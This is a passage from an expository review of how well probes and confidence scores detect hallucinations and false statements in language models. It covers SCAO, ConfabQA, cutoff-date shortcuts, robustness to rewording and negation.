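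On Explain, by contrast, the margin fell from 0.153 to 0.067 for the 8B model and from 0.160 to 0.089 for the 70B model. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes generalize poorly when the answers are long. Alternatively, the probe may have used cues in the original Explain questions that sBERT did not detect. Part of the original 0.153 margin would then have come from the questions and disappeared when the topics changed.

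The result also depends on the measure. Seo and colleagues say that the trends hold for accuracy, but on HotpotQA the 8B probe's margin in accuracy was only 0.3 points after filtering. Before filtering, it was 6.9 points by the printed figure, or 3.0 using the AQE from the main table. The 70B model's margin fell from 3.2 points to 0.5. Accuracy is the less informative measure here because most answers in the filtered set are wrong.

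Even where the margin in AUROC grows, this may only be because there is more room for it. On ParaRel, the room above the 8B baseline grew from 0.174 to 0.424. Dividing each margin by that room, as Ashuach and colleagues do, gives these percentages:

| Question set | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35% | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| ParaRel | 35% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
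| Mintaka (filter and new topics) | 31% | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Explain | 50% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

On the three sets with short answers, the probe closes about a third of the gap both before and after filtering. The doubling on ParaRel becomes a small fall for the 8B model. So there isn't much evidence that filtering makes a probe rely more on the model. But on short factual questions, the probe keeps an advantage over sBERT after the easiest cues are removed.

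### Confidence in a one-word answer

Since a probe tends to learn whatever predicts the label most easily, Seo and colleagues also tried a detector with less opportunity to learn topics. They call it SCAO, for Semantic Compression by Answering in One word. It adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to answer in only one word, and then reads a confidence score from the probabilities for the first token of the answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

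The score is the average probability of the *n* most likely first tokens. The training data determine both *n*, which can be from 1 to 30, and the cutoff for classifying an answer as correct, but only *n* affects the AUROC. On Mintaka, the score correlated best with correctness when *n* was around 15.

The reason for asking for one word is that the start of an ordinary answer often has little to do with what the model knows. Asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, LLaMA-3-8B tends to begin by repeating the title, which is an easy and therefore likely continuation whether or not the model knows the book. With the one-word instruction, its most likely first token was "Tw", the beginning of "Twilight", the series that the book belongs to. According to Seo and colleagues, the first token repeated part of the name in 84.5% of Explain's test prompts under the normal instruction and in 12.1% under the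 one-word instruction. (Their table has the two columns the other way round, but the example supports the text.)

They use only the first token because later tokens can have high probabilities even when the answer is wrong. In one example, the model answers a request about Obama with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The probabilities are close to zero for "Harry Potter" but close to one by the end of the title, because the first words make the last ones predictable. Averaging over the whole answer would hide the low probabilities at the start.

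Seo and colleagues also compare the method to searching a database in which each document has a vector. If the database has many documents about Newton and few about Lincoln, a query about Newton finds more close matches. A language model similarly compares its last hidden state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a one-word answer reduces the influence of grammar on the result. The analogy explains why the method might work, but a model can also be confident in a wrong word.

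A detector that uses a single number, such as a confidence score, can't learn a different rule for each topic, as a probe can, because a score of 0.3 could come from a question on any topic. Topic differences can still help the detector if the score happens to be higher on easier topics.

The next table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B before and after the changes to each dataset. For Mintaka, "after" means with both the type filter and the new topics. The last column gives the results of combining the hidden state with the 30 highest first-token probabilities under the one-word instruction.

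| Question set | Ordinary confidence | One-word confidence (SCAO) | Probe with one-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.749 → 0.688 | 0.777 → 0.738 | 0.834 → 0.755 |
| ParaRel | 0.710 → 0.595 | 0.692 → 0.731 | 0.890 → 0.761 |
| Mintaka | 0.649 → 0.692 | 0.721 → 0.755 | 0.794 → 0.749 |
| Explain | 0.495 → 0.506 | 0.629 → 0.623 | 0.854 → 0.700 |

SCAO's results shifted by at most 0.04 on any of the four sets, while the probe alone dropped by 0.184 on ParaRel and 0.161 on Explain. SCAO started well behind the probe on every set but was ahead on HotpotQA, ParaRel and Mintaka after the changes. Its lead on HotpotQA was under one point for the 8B model and four points for the 70B model. This is impressive for a score with almost nothing to train, especially on ParaRel, where SCAO had been far below the AQE.

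Combining SCAO with the probe gave the best score after the changes on every set except Mintaka, where SCAO alone was slightly better. Ha and Vo (2025) had similarly mixed results in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* when they added probabilities and entropies to probes and tested the probes on unfamiliar datasets. The extra features usually helped but sometimes made the probe worse. In some of the failures, the probe gave these features too little weight compared with the thousands of hidden-state entries.

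SCAO does poorly on long answers. On Explain it scored about 0.62, below the probe both before and after the split, and it did no better with the 70B model (0.572 and 0.595). SCAO instructs the model to answer in one word, but that word is not the explanation that needs checking. The paper's grading prompt also counts an answer as false if any part of it is wrong, so a model that correctly connects *Breaking Dawn* with *Twilight* can still be marked false for getting the publication date wrong later in its answer.

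In their September 2025 abstract, Seo and colleagues said SCAO performed strongly and consistently. They dropped it from the revised abstract and now advise great caution with any long-answer results based on confidence scores or hidden states.

### Why a score can fall on new topics

A probe's score may fall after a domain-disjoint split because a cue it relied on no longer helps. It may also fall because almost any classifier does worse on material unlike its training data, including one that detects a signal of stored knowledge. If that signal differs slightly between the hidden states for film and geography questions, a probe trained on film will detect it poorly in geography. Both explanations predict a lower score, so the split alone cannot distinguish them.

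Ha and Vo provide a good illustration because they kept the test questions, and therefore the cues in them, fixed. They trained probes on the hidden states of Llama2-7B at the end of its answers and tested them on TriviaQA. The probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the one trained on SQuAD and 0.56 for the one trained on Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. Moving between datasets is a bigger change than moving between topics within one, so we can't assume falls of the same size on Mintaka or ParaRel.

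The AQE has the same difficulty, because the sBERT classifier is also trained on one set of topics and tested on another. Suppose that a model correctly answers 80% of science and sports questions but only 30% of history and music questions. A question-only baseline trained on science and history has no data showing that the model does better on sports than on music. If it gives sports and music questions the same score, its AUROC on them is 0.5. The same baseline would reach 0.75 if it were trained on other sports and music questions.

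The sports and music questions are full of cues in both cases. A low AQE after a domain-disjoint split shows that the cues learned in training don't transfer, but it doesn't measure how many cues the test questions contain. A confidence score that happens to be higher on sports than on music could still benefit from those cues without any training. The 0.576 for ParaRel's new domains therefore doesn't rule out that they are as lopsided as the old ones.

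This also makes the margin harder to interpret, because after a split, subtracting the AQE from the probe's score compares how well two classifiers transfer. A large language model may represent a question's difficulty or a name's fame in a way that carries over to new topics better than sBERT's vectors do. The margin would then grow even if the probe used nothing specific to the model.

The confidence scores help somewhat to tell the explanations apart, since unfamiliar topics can affect them only through the choice of *n*. When Mintaka's topics changed, the 8B model's ordinary confidence score rose from 0.646 to 0.692 and SCAO rose from 0.720 to 0.755, but the probe fell from 0.757 to 0.728. The new test questions were evidently not harder to rank in general, so the probe probably fell because it was trained on other topics or on fewer questions. For the 70B model, both confidence scores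 hardly changed, while the probe fell by 0.045.

The ParaRel results are harder to interpret. Ordinary confidence fell by 0.115, which is too much to attribute to *n* alone, while SCAO rose by 0.039. The 16 new domains must differ from the old 15 in ways that affect even a detector with almost no training. Some of the probe's drop from 0.888 to 0.703 may have the same cause, so the drop is not a clean measure of how much the probe depended on recognizing domains.

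Results from Dubanowska and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. On the three tasks in RAGTruth, their logistic-regression probe for LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.80 when they pooled the tasks, but 0.69, 0.66 and 0.64 within them. Within a single task, the probe gains nothing from recognizing the task, and the material is still familiar. In a separate comparison, with settings chosen for the pooled data, probes scored between 0.56 and 0.60 on the task they were trained for and between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. Both effects seem to be present, and the drop from pooled to within-task scores is the one that shows reliance on the cue.

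The same approach would work for topics. An experimenter can keep the regrouped test questions and train two versions of the probe on equally large sets, one with other questions from the same topics and one with questions from different topics. The difference in their performance shows how much worse the probe does on unfamiliar topics. Training sBERT in both ways would show how well the test questions alone predict whether an answer is right. Another option is to balance right and wrong answers within each topic, which removes the topic cue while keeping every topic in the training data.

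## Writing new questions that break a misleading pattern: ConfabQA

Filtering and balancing can only use existing questions. If a set has hardly any old facts that the model gets wrong, the experimenter has to find some and write questions about them. Vladimir Kazei did this for one cue, the date of the event in the question. Kazei released the resulting set of 784 questions, ConfabQA, in November 2026 with *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*.

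### When "recent" and "wrong" go together

A language model's training text ends at a date called its training cutoff. The model usually gets questions about later events wrong and questions about famous older facts right. If a test contains only these two kinds of question, nearly all the wrong answers will be about recent events. A detector can then score well by working out when the event happened, and the question often names the year.

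Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a probe on Llama2-7B to distinguish BBC headlines from 2020, which were probably in the model's training data, from headlines from 2024, after the model's release. The probe was about 80% accurate. They matched the two groups for length and meaning, which removes the most obvious differences. But a headline can still name a politician or an event that places it in 2024, so this accuracy doesn't establish that the probe detected whether a headline was in the training data.

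Research on membership inference had the same problem. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, and several test sets used texts from after the training cutoff as their examples of text the model hadn't seen. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts alone, with no access to the model under attack. Its AUROC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages about events, mostly because of the years mentioned in the passages. The attack published with WikiMIA had scored 0.74 on LLaMA-30B. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), word counts scored 0.753 on research papers split by date, and the best published attack scored 0.745.

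*CheckMIABench* (2026) tests membership inference attacks with the cue removed. It uses a cleaned split of the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and text-only classifiers find no signal in that split. No attack did significantly better than chance on it, across models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. ConfabQA tests hallucination probes in a similar way.

### Old facts that a small model gets wrong

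The usual mix of questions includes almost no old facts that the model gets wrong. Kazei fills this gap with questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. One asks who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards for *In the Heat of the Night*. Rod Steiger's win predates any model's cutoff by decades, but a small model may well not have stored it. A detector that relies on the date will rate the model's answer as reliable whether or not it is correct.

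The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and each one is well-known, obscure or post-cutoff. Kazei generated them with Google's Gemini in 21 files, each following a template. In one file, every question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year, and only the year distinguishes an obscure question from a post-cutoff one.

Kazei also tried sports questions, but dropped them after Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in the study, gave a wrong answer or a refusal to each of the 26 trial questions. With no right answers among the older questions, a detector would have had nothing to distinguish from the wrong ones.

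Qwen3-1.7B answered the final set as follows. The same model graded the answers, as right, wrong or a refusal.

| Category | Questions | Right | Refused | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 | 33.3% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 | 19.5% |

The obscure questions weaken the pattern in the pooled data only slightly. If we count pairs as in the invented science and history example, a detector that uses only which side of the cutoff a question falls on would have an AUROC of 0.68 without the obscure questions and 0.66 with them. They are mainly useful because they make possible a second test on the 296 older questions alone, where the cutoff can't help the detector and the model still gets about half wrong.

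Kazei's correctness label counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures, but a refusal isn't a hallucination. The study therefore has another target, which leaves out right answers and distinguishes refusals from made-up answers.

### Four baselines, from word counts to difficulty

The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question. With only 784 questions, a classifier with a weight for each of the hidden state's 2,048 numbers would badly overfit, so Kazei compresses them to 16 before fitting a logistic regression. Kazei runs five-fold cross-validation separately for each of 29 layers and uses the best layer's score as the probe's score.

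Kazei compares it with four baselines that never see the hidden state:

1. TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of neighboring words and gives less weight to those that occur in many questions.
2. A handful of measured features, such as the question's length, the year it names and the number of capitalized words.
3. The same features plus the domain.
4. The same features and domain plus the category: well-known, obscure or post-cutoff.

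The fourth baseline uses the question's category, which gives it information beyond the text: an annotator's judgment of how hard the question should be. Beating it is therefore a stricter test than beating word counts. But unlike the AQE, none of the four baselines uses a pretrained text encoder. The margins below are over the strongest of the four. They are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, and aren't comparable with the differences in AUROC in earlier sections.

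| What the classifier predicts (Qwen3-1.7B) | Larger class | TF-IDF | Text features | + domain | + category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Right answer, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Right answer, obscure only | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
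| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Question from after the cutoff | 62.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | left out | 98.2 | +3.0 |

The baselines account for most of the difference between an accuracy of 82.4% and the 70% that comes from always predicting failure. Each of the three margins for correctness is smaller than the standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across the five parts of the data (3.1, 3.8 and 6.3 points).

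Kazei repeated the comparison on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of right answers and failures. The margin averaged +4.3 on all questions and was positive in every subsample. It averaged +1.3 on the older questions and +1.0 on the obscure ones, and both ranges included zero. So there may be a small real effect on the full set.

That full set is also the only one of the three with refusals, since Qwen refused only questions from after the cutoff. A probe that detects an upcoming refusal would score higher on that set without any information about stored facts.

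On the older questions, the text features reach 81%, far above the 52.7% for always guessing the larger class. Since the cutoff no longer separates these questions, the main cue is the domain. Qwen got 77% of the older history questions right and 62% of the culture ones, but only 29% in science and 27% in cinema. Predicting "right" for history and culture and "wrong" for science and cinema would be correct 71% of the time.

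The last row of the table concerns a different kind of claim, that a model can detect where its knowledge ends. A probe identifies post-cutoff questions with 98% accuracy, but the text alone is enough to identify them with 94 to 95% accuracy, mostly from the year. Kazei therefore uses this row to check that the cue is present, not as evidence about the model.

The hidden state clearly improves predictions of refusals. The margin is 7.4 points overall and 9.6 among post-cutoff questions, about four times the variation between parts of the data. Kazei attributes this to the fact that the model itself determines whether it refuses. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the hidden state just before the first word has to contain whatever produces that opening. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent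 correctness anywhere.

### Gemma and Llama on the same questions

Kazei ran the same experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and again used Qwen3-1.7B as the grader. The third row below comes from counting pairs again, and the margins are in percentage points.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Right, after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
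| AUROC from the cutoff alone | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Correctness margin, all questions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Correctness margin, before the cutoff | +3.0 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, margin | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |

ConfabQA barely breaks the misleading pattern for Llama, which answered only one of 488 post-cutoff questions correctly. Llama's probe predicts correctness with 94.3% accuracy, the highest of the three, but predicting "right" for every question before the cutoff and "wrong" for every question after it would score 92.6%.

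Llama answered about three quarters of the obscure questions correctly, which left too few failures to conclude much. It failed 57 of the older questions and, judging from the published totals, roughly 25 of those failures were refusals. On balanced subsamples, its margin for the older questions rose to +11.4, but when Kazei resampled individual questions, the interval ran from −2.0 to +8.5.

Llama's margin for refusals is small because it refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed on, which makes the date nearly as good a predictor of its refusals as the hidden state.

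### PopQA and TriviaQA

Kazei also used two existing question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, for which the training cutoff should matter much less. PopQA consists of short questions built from facts in the Wikidata database. Kazei sampled 800 of these at a time, split equally across five levels of answer popularity, and sampled TriviaQA at random. All the classifiers used equal numbers of right answers and failures. The last three columns leave out refusals.

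| Set and model | Margin, refusals included | Best text baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | 61.6 | 82.4 | +20.8 |
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | 75.9 | 79.2 | +3.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | +21.3 | 56.5 | 74.2 | +17.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | +9.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 | +9.4 |

A similar control removed almost all of Qwen's correctness signal on ConfabQA but left a large signal for Llama on TriviaQA. Qwen's result alone could suggest that probes detect only features of the question, and Llama's alone could suggest the opposite, so Kazei recommends testing at least two model families. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's later training, which included a stage aimed at factual accuracy, but ran no experiment to isolate its effect.

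Refusals don't explain it either. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and 31% of the TriviaQA questions, but most of its margin remains when the refusals are excluded.

The evidence for a gap between the two models on PopQA is much weaker than it looks, though. Kazei writes that a lower baseline doesn't account for the gap, but in the published figures the probes differ by only 3.2 points and the baselines by 14.3. Llama's baseline was trained on 102 examples per class, and Qwen's on 355. A classifier based on word counts does much worse with few examples, because it can't use words it hasn't seen. If Llama's baseline had matched Qwen's 75.9%, Llama's margin would have been 6.5 points. On TriviaQA the baselines differ by 3.5 points and the probes by 4.8, so that contrast is better supported, although the numbers of examples again differ (179 and 400).

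Word counts also don't show whether an unfamiliar name is famous, so part of Llama's margin could come from fame. A baseline as strong as the outside models that Ashuach and colleagues used might shrink Kazei's margins considerably. Even a modestly stronger baseline would help. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities that a request calls for, adds longer word sequences and a sentence encoder called E5 to the word counts. Its probes still did better on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording.

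### Does the same probe work on another dataset?

Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and applied it to the other two without refitting. Llama's probes beat always guessing the larger class by 18.9 points on their own dataset and 15.2 points on the others, keeping 81% of their margin. Gemma's margin fell from +13.1 to −7.0 points, and Qwen's fell from +8.7 to −1.2.

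That difference is striking, but the 81% refers to the margin over always guessing the larger class, so it doesn't measure how much of the lead over the text baselines survived. This test also counts refusals as failures, and Llama refuses often on all three datasets, so its probes may be transferring a refusal signal as well as a correctness signal. Probes transferred to ConfabQA reached about 94% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for the rule based on the cutoff. The probe trained on ConfabQA was right on 79.8% of PopQA, less than the 87.3% for always predicting failure.

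### Weak points in the questions and the grading

The study is a single-author preprint that covers models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and its results may not hold for larger ones.

The results are sensitive to the choice of grader. Gemini regraded all of Qwen's ConfabQA answers, and its grades matched Qwen's own on 87% of them. Under Gemini's stricter labels, the correctness probe's lead over TF-IDF rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points, and the refusal probe's lead fell from 7.7 to 3.9. Both shifts are larger than any of Qwen's correctness margins in the table. Gemini had also generated the questions, so it wasn't a fully independent grader.

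Kazei didn't systematically check the reference answers before the experiments. A later automated audit of 400 post-cutoff items, whose findings nobody has verified, flagged 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. It also found 63 groups of near-duplicates. The recorded dates of 107 post-cutoff items fall before the stated cutoff. Errors in reference answers can be hard to spot. For example, an early version asked for the muon's half-life but gave its mean lifetime, which is about 44% longer.

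Near-duplicates and shared templates can put almost the same question in both training and test data. Kazei expects this overlap to help the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but didn't run a split that keeps each template in only one of the two sets.

The obscure category has only about 31 questions in each of the five test parts, so a single answer changes the accuracy on that part by three points. Taking the best of 29 layers also favors the probe. When Kazei shuffled the labels to remove any real signal, the best layer still beat the baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by 1.3 or more in one case out of twenty. This advantage is too small to matter for refusals, but it isn't negligible next to a margin of 2.4 points.

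Most of the recent questions still name a year, so they are easy to identify from the text alone. Rewriting them without dates would weaken this cue but probably not remove it. Abstracts of research papers rarely contain dates, yet Meeus and colleagues still used word counts to separate older abstracts from newer ones with an AUROC of 0.60, because the topics had changed.

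## Rewording true and false statements and retraining the detector

ConfabQA adds new facts to break a misleading pattern. Another way to test a detector is to keep the facts and change the wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, odd word order and translation, then trained new detectors on the altered text.

The task differs slightly from hallucination prediction because the model reads a statement that someone else wrote, and the detector predicts whether that statement is true. The label is therefore the same for every model, as in SelfAware. Researchers who build such detectors hope that a signal for "this is false" would also work on a model's own claims.

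### One statement in several forms

The first row of this table comes from True-False, a dataset of simple statements on six topics. The other rows illustrate the alterations.

| Alteration | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scandium has the atomic number of 21. | True |
| Typos | Scandum has the atonic number of 21. | True |
| Punctuation noise | Scandium h;as the ato!mic number, of 21. | True |
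| Unusual word order | The atomic number of 21, Scandium has. | True |
| Translation | Le scandium a le numéro atomique 21. | True |
| Negation | Scandium does not have the atomic number of 21. | False |

Haller and colleagues used software for all of these. To imitate typos, they made up to five random character edits. They inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25 characters in the mildest version and every 5 in the harshest. They call the unusual word order "Yoda speak", after the *Star Wars* character. A translation model produced the French and Spanish versions.

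They did the same with three multiple-choice sets: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that often need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For these, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers, and the detector had to predict whether that answer was right.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliar wording

To compare such different alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

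perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 6.3. If a typo lowers the second probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 25, so a single odd token matters a lot in a short statement.

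High perplexity is a proxy for wording unlike the model's training text, which most developers don't publish. The OLMo models are an exception. For one of them, Haller and colleagues counted how often six-token sequences from each version of True-False occurred in a public training corpus. Versions with more frequent sequences had lower perplexity (correlation −0.69). This is decent support for using perplexity as a proxy on English text, but the comparison covers only 12 versions of one dataset.

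### What retraining rules out

A transferred detector is trained on one kind of wording and tested on another. If it does worse on the new wording, the hidden states may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may still separate them along a different direction, which the detector doesn't use. The same two explanations are possible when a probe does worse on a domain-disjoint split.

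Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe for each alteration and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. If a retrained probe does worse, the reason can't be that it was trained only on ordinary wording.

They used two kinds of probe, a linear one equivalent to logistic regression and a small neural network. Both read the hidden state at the last token. They chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for every alteration, so a truth signal that moved to a later layer would appear to be lost.

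A third detector, P(True), needs no training. The prompt contains six worked examples, followed by a question about whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

### Scores fall as perplexity rises

The experiment covered more than 2,000 probes and ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar.

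Haller and colleagues plotted the AUROC for each alteration against its average perplexity and summarized each plot by the slope of a fitted line. For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, the slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for P(True). (The main text gives −0.43 to the linear probe and the appendix gives it to the neural network, but the difference is well within the error.)

| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | P(True) | Neural-network probe on MMLU |
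|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.66 |

All columns except the last are for True-False. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but some are below −1. That would be impossible if both perplexity and AUROC were measured in standard deviations, because each slope would then equal a correlation. They must have used some other scaling, so the slopes don't convert into points of AUROC. The slopes are safest for comparing detectors on the same model and dataset, where the perplexities are identical.

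On Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, both probes declined much faster than P(True). P(True) comes from the model's own output, so if it holds up on altered text, the model must still have some information about truth that the probes don't detect. The choice of layers may be one reason. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. In a model with 80 layers, this leaves more than half of the network untested between layer 28 and the eighth from last. Another possibility is that P(True) declined more slowly because it started lower.

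The same caution applies to Gemma's nearly flat slopes. A flat slope can mean that the truth signal survives every alteration, or that the probe never detected one. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 before any alteration.

Llama 3.1 8B had its steepest decline on MMLU, with a slope of −1.76. This figure comes from 11 of MMLU's topics, including three high-school history topics whose questions are roughly ten times as long as most others. The slopes for these three topics are between −1.80 and −2.04, compared with −0.57 for sociology. Across all of MMLU's topics, the slope was −0.53.

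### Lost meaning, harder reading or fragile knowledge

Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is itself brittle, meaning that it depends on wording close to the training text. The simplest objection is that the model never knew many of the facts. To check this, the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original wording. AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it declined at least as fast. The slope was −0.67 for both the neural-network probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59, respectively, on all questions.

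So missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline. Some correct answers are lucky guesses among four options, but surely not most of them. The test is much weaker evidence about whether the model could still parse the altered text, because the selection used answers to the original questions. A person who knows the atomic number of scandium may fail to recognize it in a badly garbled sentence, and we wouldn't call that knowledge brittle. A better check would select questions that the model still answers correctly after the alteration, although rewording can change the model's answers and therefore the labels.

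Some alterations also change a statement's meaning. The scandium statement has 37 characters, two of them digits. If five typos fall at random positions, there is about a 24% chance that at least one hits a digit and turns "21" into something like "27". The statement is then false, but its label is still "true". Most statements are less likely to become false this way, but when one does, a detector can match the wrong label only by accident.

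The unusual word order is better evidence, because it keeps every word and the meaning. AUROC still fell in proportion to perplexity, as it did with typos and punctuation noise. But reordering may also make the statement harder to read. The probe reads the last token, and in the original statement the number that determines whether it is true comes right before that token, while the reordered version ends with the word "has".

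Translation doesn't fit the pattern, because it lowered the AUROC more than the other alterations did without measurably raising the perplexity. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that the truth signal can degrade even in familiar-looking text. But translation errors could also have lowered the AUROC, and perplexity isn't really comparable across languages, because a French word may split into more tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict.

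The probes may also have relied partly on how expected a statement sounds. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is a more likely string of words than the same sentence with the wrong country, and typos disturb that difference. Haller and colleagues didn't report how well a statement's perplexity alone predicts its label. Without that baseline, we can't rule out that this cue accounts for a good deal of the 0.96 on the original statements.

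### Medical questions in four styles

Haller and colleagues note that stray punctuation is hardly natural and that realistic paraphrases are difficult to generate reliably. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such paraphrases. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and produced each question-answer pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang.

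The shorthand and slang versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes on the textbook style and tested them on the other styles without retraining them. The average AUROC across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters fell by 0.095, from 0.775 to about 0.68.

The drop is about a third of the probe's lead over guessing, though they consider it modest. They picked the best layer separately for each style using the test questions, which favors the probe. With two other ways of choosing the layer, the drop ranges from 0.080 to 0.160.

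Training on a mix of all four styles recovered 0.061 on average, so a good part of the loss arose because the probes had not been trained on the new wording. In a transfer test, this part of the loss wrongly looks like information missing from the hidden states. The biggest gains, of over 0.12, were on clinical shorthand.

Together, the two studies suggest that noise and rewriting have different effects. A large rise in perplexity doesn't have to destroy the truth signal if a competent writer preserves the meaning. But the sizes of the drops are hard to compare because the starting scores were so different (0.96 or more versus 0.775).

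### Negation and the direction of truth

Negation is a good test of what a detector has learned because a small change in wording reverses the label. In an early experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B with plain statements from True-False and related data, then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

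At one late layer, the probe was 82% accurate on plain scientific facts it hadn't trained on and 37% accurate on negated ones. About half of the negated statements were true, so 37% is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18%, and this one was between that and chance. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the plain versions of the test facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 57%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but isn't truth.

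When Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements, the AUROC didn't fall. They infer that the earlier failure was a fault of the trained probe and not of the model's hidden states. This seems right, but a retrained probe can succeed without using the word "not". Since all the statements are negated, it can detect whether scandium and 21 belong together and then reverse its answer. P(True) can't be retrained to reverse its answers in this way, and its AUROC did drop noticeably on negated statements.

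In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a shortcut very similar to this one in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe at every layer on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested each probe on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

From layer 4 onwards, the probe was nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. Retraining on negated statements would have hidden the problem, because probes trained that way also score highly from early layers.

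The explanation involves two directions in the space of hidden states, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described in *Truth is Universal* (2024). One separates true from false statements regardless of negation. The other, the polarity direction, scores true statements higher than false ones when they are plain and lower when they are negated. Both "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and its negation would score high on it, so it behaves like a measure of whether the two things a statement mentions belong together.

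At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12, the only layer Bürger's team analyzed, is a transitional stage in the model.

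A probe trained on plain statements can't distinguish the two directions, since both give the right answer. In early layers, it learns the stronger one. This may also explain some of the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, but it can't explain all of them, because they used late layers of an older model. Mishra and colleagues still found that probes rejected correct medical sentences containing a negation.

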